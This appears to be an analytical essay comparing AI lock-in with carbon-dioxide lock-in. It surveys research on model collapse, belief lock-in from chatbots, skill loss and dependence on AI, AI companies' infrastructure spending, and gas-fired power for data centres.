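Developers train new models on text from the internet, which now includes the output of older models. Detection tools have limited success in telling this output from human writing. The computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained on the output of earlier models lose information about the original data, an effect called model collapse. Rare cases disappear from the output first, and eventually it hardly resembles the original data.

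A very simple model shows why this happens. Suppose it learns only the average height of a population, starting from a sample of 100 real people, and that heights have a standard deviation of about 10 cm. It then generates 100 heights scattered around its estimate, and the next generation learns from those. Each generation adds a small random error to the errors it inherited. The table gives the typical error in the estimated average.

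| What each generation learns from | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the previous generation's output | 1.0 cm | 3.2 cm | 10.0 cm |
| The original data plus all output since | 1.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 100 new real people each time, plus all earlier ones | 1.0 cm | 0.3 cm | 0.1 cm |

In the top row, the estimate drifts without limit. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), this loss is irreversible when every generation trains on the same amount of data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) notes that Shumailov's experiments used no real data after the first generation.

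Developers keep their old data, so the middle row is closer to what they do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping it can prevent collapse. The model still ends up worse than one trained on real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out and the bottom row shows, because invented heights contain no new information about real people.

*Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the debate, reports a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof assumes that the synthetic data come from a different distribution than the real data. Results from large experiments are less alarming. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training with synthetic data does not necessarily make a large model worse. Mixing in rephrased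 versions of real text worked well, but textbook-style synthetic text showed signs of collapse.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, shows that researchers use the term in several ways, sometimes within one paper, and that some definitions contradict each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers the most useful distinction for the climate comparison. It analyzes models that learn from one another and finds that a model collapses only if some of its data can be traced back to a source with no stable information of its own. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learned from stable sources.

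AI-written text will therefore stay on the internet more or less permanently, but the damage to later models is avoidable as long as someone keeps good human-written data. Developers have a strong incentive to keep it, because they lose customers if their models get worse. A power company has no such incentive to prevent the damage from its carbon dioxide emissions, so contaminated training data looks like one of the weaker counterparts to carbon dioxide.

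### Beliefs that AI has reinforced

Beliefs are harder to archive. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could trap a whole population in false beliefs. Companies train chatbots partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. The chatbot repeats those views to its users, who take it for an independent source and become more confident in them. The next version then learns from their increased confidence.

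Their mathematical model has *N* participants, one of which is an AI and the other *N* − 1 its users. All of them are trying to estimate the same unknown number. The users never talk to each other, but each keeps making their own imprecise measurements and also consults the AI. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, 1 means trusting it as much as one's own, and anything higher means trusting it more. The population locks in to a false answer if

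(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose one user becomes more confident by one unit. The AI picks up λ₁ units of that and passes λ₁ × λ₂ to each of its *N* − 1 users, so one round trip turns one unit of confidence into (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units without any new evidence. If that product is 0.9, the total levels off at ten units. If it is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and early measurement errors outweigh everything that people learn later. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several values of this product. At 0.9 the group found the truth, at 1.0 it still moved towards the truth but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong answer.

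With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in each direction are enough to reach the threshold. A chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily exceed it, because, as Qiu and colleagues caution, people discount each individual's view more heavily as a group grows. If the AI simply averages its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning that lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

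The group also simulated the process in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an "authority", which read all 100 opinions and summarised them for the participants. On all four topics, opinions that started out divided were nearly identical after 200 rounds and lay near one end of the scale. But the participants were language models instructed to trust the authority, and they received no new facts during the debate, so their agreement is not surprising.

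The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with a copy of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts from these conversations, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

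They then checked whether diversity began to fall faster when a new version of the model replaced the old one, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, it did at all three updates they had data for, although results for one update were mixed on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

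Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occur. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of these could change what people ask about. People may also raise fewer topics without changing their opinions on any of them. Randomised trials would be more convincing, and chatbot companies are best placed to run them.

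The climate comparison depends on whether such beliefs would last after the chatbot was gone, and in the model they would not. Each person keeps their own measurements separate from what the AI tells them, so if λ₂ drops to zero, they fall back at once on that private evidence, which by then is very accurate. Real people rarely remember where they got an idea, so they would probably recover more slowly, and a false belief that had reached textbooks or laws could survive without any AI. The WildChat data can't settle whether false beliefs last, because the chatbot was available for most of the year. A better test would take a chatbot away from half of its users and ask both groups a year later what they believed.

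## How people and organisations come to depend on AI

People depend on an AI system when losing it would leave them worse off than they were before they adopted it. This is the closest AI counterpart to behavioural lock-in, such as a commuter's habit of driving. Taking a chatbot away from half of its users would show how well they work without it.

Dependence is easy to confuse with usefulness. Suppose an accountant takes ten hours to prepare a set of accounts by hand and two hours with an AI system. If the system disappears after a year and the job takes her ten hours again, she has lost only the eight hours it was saving her, which is a measure of its usefulness. If the job now takes fourteen hours, because she is out of practice and has deleted her old templates, the extra four hours are dependence. Someone who complains during an outage may have lost only the time the system was saving,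 and so may not be dependent on it.

### How the cost of stopping grows

Jaeho Kim and colleagues call the problem of dependence on AI "AI lock-in" in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*. They argue that excessive reliance on AI makes people lose skills, leaves them less able to function independently, and exposes society to harm when the systems fail or someone tampers with them. They write that safety researchers have concentrated on making models behave as intended and on regulating effects such as unemployment, but have neglected dependence. They think lock-in has already begun for individuals, societies and nations, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make its effects far worse.

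Kim and colleagues develop the argument through scenarios ranging from one person's fading skills to the failure of a country's infrastructure. Scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how far along anyone is.

An insurer's claims office might come to depend on AI in stages. Claims handlers who approve the AI's assessments all day stop making their own, and become slower and less accurate at assessing claims. The office then stops training junior staff, because the simple claims they used to learn on now go to the AI. Managers reorganise the work around the system, promising customers an answer within the hour and cutting the staff from forty to fifteen. Even if those fifteen kept all their skills, they could not do the work of forty. Eventually the old method is lost, because the people who knew it have retired and nobody has kept the manuals up to date.

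When a profession stops training people to work without AI, it loses the skill as its members retire, much as a country's stock of power plants turns over. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members with 40-year careers, so 25 retire each year, and from today every newcomer learns only to supervise the AI. After ten years 750 members can still do the work by hand, and after thirty years 250 can. If the AI disappeared then, each veteran would have to retrain three colleagues, which would be inconvenient but possible. After 39 years there would be 25 veterans, each with 39 pupils. The difficulty of giving up the AI rises slowly for decades and then very steeply, and the profession's output need not fall at any point. The steep rise would come sooner if veterans got out of practice.

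Researchers have mostly studied the beginning of this chain, the effect of AI on what individuals can do alone.

### Learning with AI and then working without it

In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them a maths tutor based on GPT-4. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, those students did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam they then sat unaided. A second version of the tutor gave teacher-written hints instead of answers and avoided most of the harm. It ran on the same model with different instructions, so any school or company could copy it.

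Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after using AI in a session of about 13 minutes. They recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first 12 problems, one group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

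Part of that gap came from how the experimenters selected participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could get the answers from the sidebar. The AI group therefore kept many of its weakest participants, while the group working alone lost many of them. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

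In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Those who ignored the AI solved 89%. This last group had practically the same experience as the control group but scored 12 points higher, so they must have been more able or more motivated in some way that the easy first test didn't detect. The people who asked for answers probably differed in the other direction, so their low scores can't be attributed entirely to the AI.

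The same pattern appears among programmers. Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished only about two minutes sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill engineers need to supervise AI-written code. Four people who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Those two groups are too small to settle much, but Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no obvious motive to find this result.

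Other experiments found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, and those in the other rooms were not allowed to use AI. Without help, the students then took a short test, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay.

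Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on the first test (control average 56.3%) and 3.9 points higher a week later (control average 50.0%). Graders also rated the AI group's second essays higher. Only about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and most of those asked it to explain things. The 9% of users who had it do the work for them handed in better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later.

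Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. This may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. People learn fractions by doing them, so an AI that supplies the answers removes the practice. People learn about carbon capture mostly by reading, and an AI that explains a hard passage or does some of the typing leaves more time for that. The experiments cannot prove this explanation, because people chose how to use the AI. The best evidence is Bastani's comparison of two tutors, because that experiment randomly assigned people to get answers or hints.

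Results in law have been mixed too. At the University of Minnesota Law School, students who had used AI to synthesise legal materials did better than other students on the next task, which everyone did without AI. Contractor and Reyes report that in a trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This is worrying because the juniors still have to learn the job. Traditionally, according to Cline (2026), a junior learns by drafting a memorandum, which a senior lawyer marks up heavily and the junior then revises. If an AI writes the first draft, the senior has none of the junior's own work to correct.

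Very few of these studies follow people for long. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments like those of Liu and Anthropic do not establish lasting skill loss. It describes a several-week study in which people did better with AI, but their accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined over that time. Another study, by Karny and colleagues, found that AI helped people while they used it but had no effect afterwards.

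An employer would have trouble noticing a loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did without it. Without the AI, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often, which could explain the gap, but a manager who saw only the assisted scores would have had no reason to check for a loss.

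### Doctors who already had the skill

Deskilling means losing a skill, whereas students and trainees may fail to gain one. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches a video image of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

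Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Across 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At face value, the doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in examinations without it, as quoted by the trade publication HMP Global Learning Network.

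*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It also notes that patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the fall in detection could be due to differences between the patients, the season, or a decline that had already begun.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 went further by taking the system away again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The Polish study used a related but different measure, so the Polish and Norwegian rows below can't be compared directly.

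| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the seven, all with fairly low rates at the start, did only a few examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's figure. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither learned from using AI nor lost skill because of it.

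The two studies conflict less than they appear to. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds that a Polish doctor found an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the figure was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12, after adjustment for differences between doctors but not between patients. The ranges overlap, so the data are consistent with either a modest loss in both countries or a loss in Poland alone.

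Another difference is that the Polish clinics had made AI part of their routine, so their doctors probably alternated between examinations with and without it, whereas the Norwegians gave it up. A doctor used to a prompt may look less carefully when it is missing, and may look carefully again once it is gone for good. If that explains the results, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit but still had their skill.

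Two other studies of colonoscopy were favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. An editorial on work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal". Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely over periods of months, but they don't show what happens to a doctor who has worked with AI for twenty years.

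### Why sensible people delegate too much

Even someone who worries about their skills may have good reason to hand work to an AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, explains why with a version of Arthur's adoption model, in which each earlier buyer makes a technology more attractive by an amount *r*. Hila's version also counts effort:

Payoff from delegating = success rate / effort + *r* × number of people who delegate

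The success rate is the quality of the finished work, and effort is what a person spends on producing and checking it. The last term is the gain from working as everyone else does. Hila assumes that the success rate falls as delegation spreads, because undetected errors multiply and people lose the ability to spot them. (In the text it may rise at first and fall only beyond some threshold, although the formula has it falling from the start.)

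The numbers in this example are invented because the paper gives none. One hundred analysts write reports. Checking an AI's work thoroughly takes two units of effort and gives a sound report 96% of the time. Accepting whatever the AI produces takes one unit and starts with a 90% chance of a sound report, but each analyst who does so lowers that chance by half a percentage point. *r* is 0.002, and analysts who check gain it from one another in the same way.

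| Analysts who delegate | Sound reports among those delegated | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 77.5% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 65% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |

An analyst is better off delegating whatever the others do. But once all 100 delegate, each gets 0.60, less than the 0.68 they got when everyone checked. If only one analyst went back to checking, that analyst would get 0.48. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in", in which careful users give in because holding out puts them at a disadvantage.

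The analysts end up worse off only if, once everyone delegates, their success rate has fallen by a larger factor than their effort. The gain from doing what everyone else does is the same whether everyone delegates or everyone checks, so it cancels out. In the example, delegating halves the effort, so the success rate has to fall by more than half. If delegating saved 90% of the effort, the success rate would have to fall below a tenth of its old level. Hila offers no data to suggest that any group of workers is close to meeting this condition.

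Delegators' clients would regret the delegation much sooner, because only 40% of the reports they receive are sound, instead of 96%, and they save no effort. Hila's payoff leaves out their losses, just as a coal plant's accounts leave out the damage from its carbon dioxide. Excessive delegation is therefore more likely to be an ordinary pollution problem, in which the people who save the effort pass the errors on to others, than a trap that delegators would give something up to escape.

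The remedies also resemble those for pollution. Hila expects that some users will go on checking because they care about being right, which can keep a group from delegating everything. Employers and regulators can also require people to disclose their use of AI, keep records of sources and submit to audits. Even without these measures, delegation lock-in could break down if errors spread until nobody can tell good work from bad.

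Students will bring their AI habits to work. Contractor and Reyes cite OpenAI figures that put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. College-age people send nearly half of its messages, and over a quarter of those messages relate to learning.

### What happens when a system is withdrawn

Taking an AI system away is the clearest test of whether people depend on it. This happened in Italy in spring 2023, when ChatGPT went offline for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data.

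Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers. They tracked the daily output of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere to separate the ban's effect from Europe-wide changes, such as a holiday or a slow week. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

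*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the same team's first attempt, reported a much larger effect, with Italian output falling by around 50% in the first two business days. The 2024 paper replaced it, and *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the outcome as no significant overall effect on quantity or quality. Citing the 50% figure as proof of dependence therefore means relying on a superseded result.

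The Italian result is weak evidence that people can give up AI easily. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so programmers had not forgotten how to work without it, firms had not rebuilt their work around it, and determined users could get round the block with a VPN. *Beyond Code* adds that the study covers only the immediate aftermath. The Italian case shows that withdrawing AI early causes little disruption, as does cancelling a power plant before it is built.

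More recent withdrawals have left rival products available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the US government in 2026 ordered a stop to the use of Anthropic's products, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for roughly 18 days. All three tested dependence on a supplier rather than on AI in general. An office that loses its usual model has to rewrite its instructions, test the replacement and perhaps negotiate a new contract, but its staff can keep working with AI.

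Substitutes can end that kind of dependence, and they are readily available. Open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, so withdrawing a dangerous model is nearly pointless after a few months. For the same reason, withdrawing a useful model does little harm to its users. An office that kept an open model on its own machines would lose some quality and little else.

Dependence on AI in general, rather than on one supplier, would show only if every supplier became unavailable at once, in a long power failure, a war or a ban that countries enforced. Kim and colleagues have that kind of event in mind when they write about national security. Nobody has observed one, so the harm from losing AI altogether has to be inferred from the skill studies, which mostly find small losses or none over short periods. Those studies don't measure the effect of staff cuts, which may be larger. An office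 that has cut its staff from forty to fifteen would be in trouble without AI even if the fifteen remembered their jobs well.

A substitute may also fail when the attachment is to one particular system. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who turn to a chatbot for comfort find it easier to do so each time and harder to go back to friends, because the chatbot is always available and never tired. Companies that measure success by time spent and return visits have reason to make it more flattering, which makes people more likely to return. The argument covers routine use as well as heavy use of AI companions. Someone attached to one model could experience its replacement as a loss even if the new model performs better on every test, which is why retiring a model like GPT-4o can upset people who have lost no capability.

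### How long recovery would take

If people did lose skills, the comparison with carbon dioxide would depend on how fast they could regain them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives the most pessimistic estimate. In its mathematical model, human ability collapses once AI performance passes a threshold, and a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. If that were right, lost skill would persist about as long as the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

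The figure comes from the model's assumptions, and it is hard to believe. People learn to read, calculate and do their jobs from nothing, most of them within a couple of decades. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. A skill could plausibly take centuries to return only if nobody could teach it and nobody had written it down. The profession of 1,000 people would need about forty years of neglect to come close to having nobody left who could teach the skill, and its successors would still have the textbooks.

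The model predicts a sudden drop in ability as AI improves and a recovery slower than the loss, and researchers could check both predictions. The Norwegian doctors showed neither, although they used AI too briefly for a strong test. The model also suggests that a small precaution would help. In one of its scenarios, people who did a fifth of their tasks without AI, the equivalent of one day a week, kept 92% more of their ability. An employer who kept this up would have slower work one day in five, but would find out every week how much the staff could still do alone.

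## Investment, company influence and competition between states

An employer whose staff stay practised in the work an AI system does can give up the system fairly easily. The companies that supply these systems would find it harder to give up AI, because they have bought buildings and chips that are worth little unless people keep using it. This is the AI counterpart of infrastructural lock-in. Institutional lock-in follows if the owners, and the governments that benefit from their spending, shape the rules to protect the investment.

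### The spending and who pays for it

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent.

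Until recently the largest technology companies could fund their investment from their own earnings, as most American firms did in Unruh's account. But in the third quarter, Amazon's investment exceeded the cash its business brought in by $33.5 billion, Alphabet's by $9.1 billion and Meta's by $2.1 billion. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. These figures are from the Financial Times, as relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

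The companies make up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could invest $1.16 trillion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta $95 billion.

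Customers are paying for much of what this investment buys. Google's quarterly cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's grew 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

### Six years against forty

How long this equipment commits its owners depends on how long it lasts. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A useful life is the period over which a company spreads an asset's cost in its accounts, and the asset may last for more or less time than that. The table compares Alphabet's six years with the 40 years that researchers usually assume for a coal plant, and assumes that value falls evenly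 over time.

| Years after purchase | Value left in a server | Value left in a coal plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 93% |
| 6 | 0% | 85% |
| 15 | 0% | 63% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

If a company bought servers at a steady rate and then stopped, half of them would reach the end of their useful lives within three years. If a power company did the same with coal plants, this would take twenty years. Both would take longer if most of the equipment were new, as it is for AI companies now and was for Chinese power companies in 2018. Server owners also stand to lose less money, since with steady purchases the value not yet written off is about three years' spending for servers and twenty years' for coal plants.

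Because servers have short lives, a company has to replace a sixth of them every year to maintain its capacity. I think this constant reinvestment is, if anything, a weaker form of lock-in.

A coal plant keeps emitting for decades without any new decision by its owner. AI servers have to be replaced every few years, and each time their owners could choose to invest less in AI.

Until the servers wear out, though, their owners have a strong incentive to keep them running. Suppose a server costs $300,000, lasts six years and uses $10,000 of electricity a year. (The numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic.) Each year of service costs $60,000, of which the owner has already spent $50,000. The owner will keep the server running even if the price of AI falls by four-fifths, while the coal plant in the earlier example would close once the price of power fell by more than half. A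 slump in demand would therefore lower the price of AI for several years before it reduced the supply.

Contracts also bind companies for longer than the chips do. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned investment for 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Some of the commitments cover chips that it plans to sell to others. Fitzgerald's figures don't show how much Alphabet would have to pay to get out of its commitments.

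When a data centre's first chips are obsolete, its owner still has the site, the cooling and the electricity connection, so installing the next generation costs much less than starting from scratch. In this respect a data centre is like a street layout, which influences what is built later.

### Who would lose if people used less AI

Shareholders and bondholders would lose first, followed by chip makers and construction firms with unfilled orders. Landlords would also be at risk. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

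Other electricity customers could also lose money if a data centre closes, because the utility still has to recover the cost of the lines and power plants it built for the site. Texas has told its regulators to make data centres pay these costs in full. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) advises developers to expect contracts with minimum bills over many years. These contracts protect households, but they also give the data centre's owner a reason to keep using power that it has to pay for anyway.

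Far less money is still at stake in AI than in fossil fuels. The four largest spenders have invested about $2 trillion over their whole history, including in warehouses and equipment they have long since written off, while Tong and colleagues estimate that there is about $22 trillion of fossil-fuel-burning equipment. But a handful of companies own most of the AI assets, so they can organise to defend them as easily as the fossil-fuel industries in Unruh's account.

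The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, and Alphabet alone lost $500 billion in a day, largely because investors thought they were spending too much. This suggests that the link between share prices and AI spending is more complicated than people often say. AI companies lack the protection from risk that regulation gave Unruh's electricity companies, and their investors can still make them slow down.

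Economic growth is a better reason for a government to worry. The four companies' quarterly spending rose from $113 billion to $207 billion in a year, which is an extra $376 billion at an annual rate, or roughly 1.2% of American output. The true contribution to growth is smaller because some of the equipment is imported and some of the buildings are abroad. Growth depends on the increase in spending, so the contribution would fall to zero if the companies kept spending at this year's record rate, and turn negative if they cut back. A government that wanted less AI would have to accept that loss of growth, probably in an election year.

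Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capable models possible, and capable models may or may not make firms more productive. The expected productivity then attracts more finance. Herrera warns that governments may respond only after this has become hard to change, though the paper is conceptual and doesn't test its claims against data. The chain resembles the cycle in which drivers' fuel taxes paid for more roads. However, fuel taxes came from people who were already driving, while much of AI's money comes from investors who expect use to grow and could quickly change their minds.

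### Gas plants for data centres

Some AI infrastructure creates carbon lock-in in the ordinary sense. Connecting a data centre to the public grid can take years, so developers are building their own gas-fired power plants on site. Engineers call these plants "behind-the-meter" because their electricity does not pass through the utility's meter.

Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks energy projects, found that American gas power capacity in development had grown by 50% in six months, to 378 gigawatts (GW) (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). Half of that, 189 GW, would directly power data centres (Down To Earth, *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, 2026). Building all 378 GW would increase American gas power capacity by about two-thirds.

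Developers won't build all the gas capacity they have proposed for data centres. The research firm Cleanview counted 97 GW of behind-the-meter capacity planned at around 60 American data centres, but only about 2 GW was running, most of it for Elon Musk's company xAI (Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026)). In November, BloombergNEF counted 165 GW of proposed gas capacity in the United States and 181 GW worldwide, though EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that this is not a forecast of construction. Martos thinks it is nearly impossible to tell the serious proposals from the fanciful ones.

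The makers of large gas turbines have order backlogs of several years, so developers are buying piston engines and small turbines derived from aircraft. Planned engine capacity for data centres more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. Both types of machine arrive sooner than efficient combined-cycle plants but release more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity.

At Davis and Socolow's figure of 83 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for each gigawatt of gas over 40 years, 189 GW would emit roughly 16 billion tonnes. Cleanview's estimate of more than 200 million tonnes a year from 97 GW is almost the same per gigawatt, and plants that run day and night would emit more. Sixteen billion tonnes is about a tenth of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C, but only 2.4% of the 658 billion tonnes that, as of 2018, existing equipment was due to emit. It would warm the planet by less than 0.01 °C. If companies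 built a tenth of the proposals, the commitment would be a tenth as large.

A gas plant that ran for 40 years would outlast six generations of chips. If demand for AI collapsed, its owner could connect it to the grid and sell the power to someone else, so the emissions could continue. Refurbished turbines and generators on trailers may not last nearly as long.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable power. Data centres can also use power sources other than gas. GZERO Media's *Fired up* reports that China has relied more on solar and hydropower for its data centres, accepting slower supply.

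### When AI growth brings clean power

Some people hope that AI companies will pay for enough wind and solar farms to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) presents a model of when that would happen.

In the model, a government first decides how much renewable capacity to make available to AI. A company then chooses the capability *x* of the AI system it will build, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow.

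Value to customers = *θ* × *x*^*λ*

Electricity needed = *k* × *x*^(1 + *α*)

Here *θ* is what customers would pay for the most capable system and *k* is the electricity it needs. *λ* measures how fast value grows with capability, and 1 + *α* measures how fast electricity use grows with it. Renewable power is cheaper but limited, so the company uses it first and buys fossil power for the rest. The government weighs the economic gains against the cost of the renewables and the damage from climate change. Capable AI reduces that damage a little, for example by improving disaster forecasts.

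The result depends on whether *λ* is at least 1 + *α*. Gui and Dai estimate 1 + *α* at 2.47, so going from half to full capability takes 5.5 times as much electricity. In their American case, *λ* is 3.46 and the value rises 11-fold, more than enough to cover the extra electricity, so the company keeps growing toward full capability. In their European case, *λ* is 1.98 and the value rises only 3.9-fold, so the company stops when the next improvement would be worth less than the electricity it needs.

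| Case | Value of the most capable AI | Value at full capability compared with half | Capability chosen | Share of electricity from dedicated renewables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $109 billion | 11.0 times | 1 | 0.6% |
| China | $34 billion | 9.1 times | 1 | 72% |
| European Union | $19 billion | 3.9 times | 0.585 | 100% |
| European Union with an American-sized market | $109 billion | 3.9 times | 1 | 12% |

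The American company would spend about $29 billion to run the most capable system entirely on fossil power and would receive $109 billion for doing so. It would therefore run the system whatever the government builds. The supply of renewables would affect its choice only if fossil power became nearly four times as expensive.

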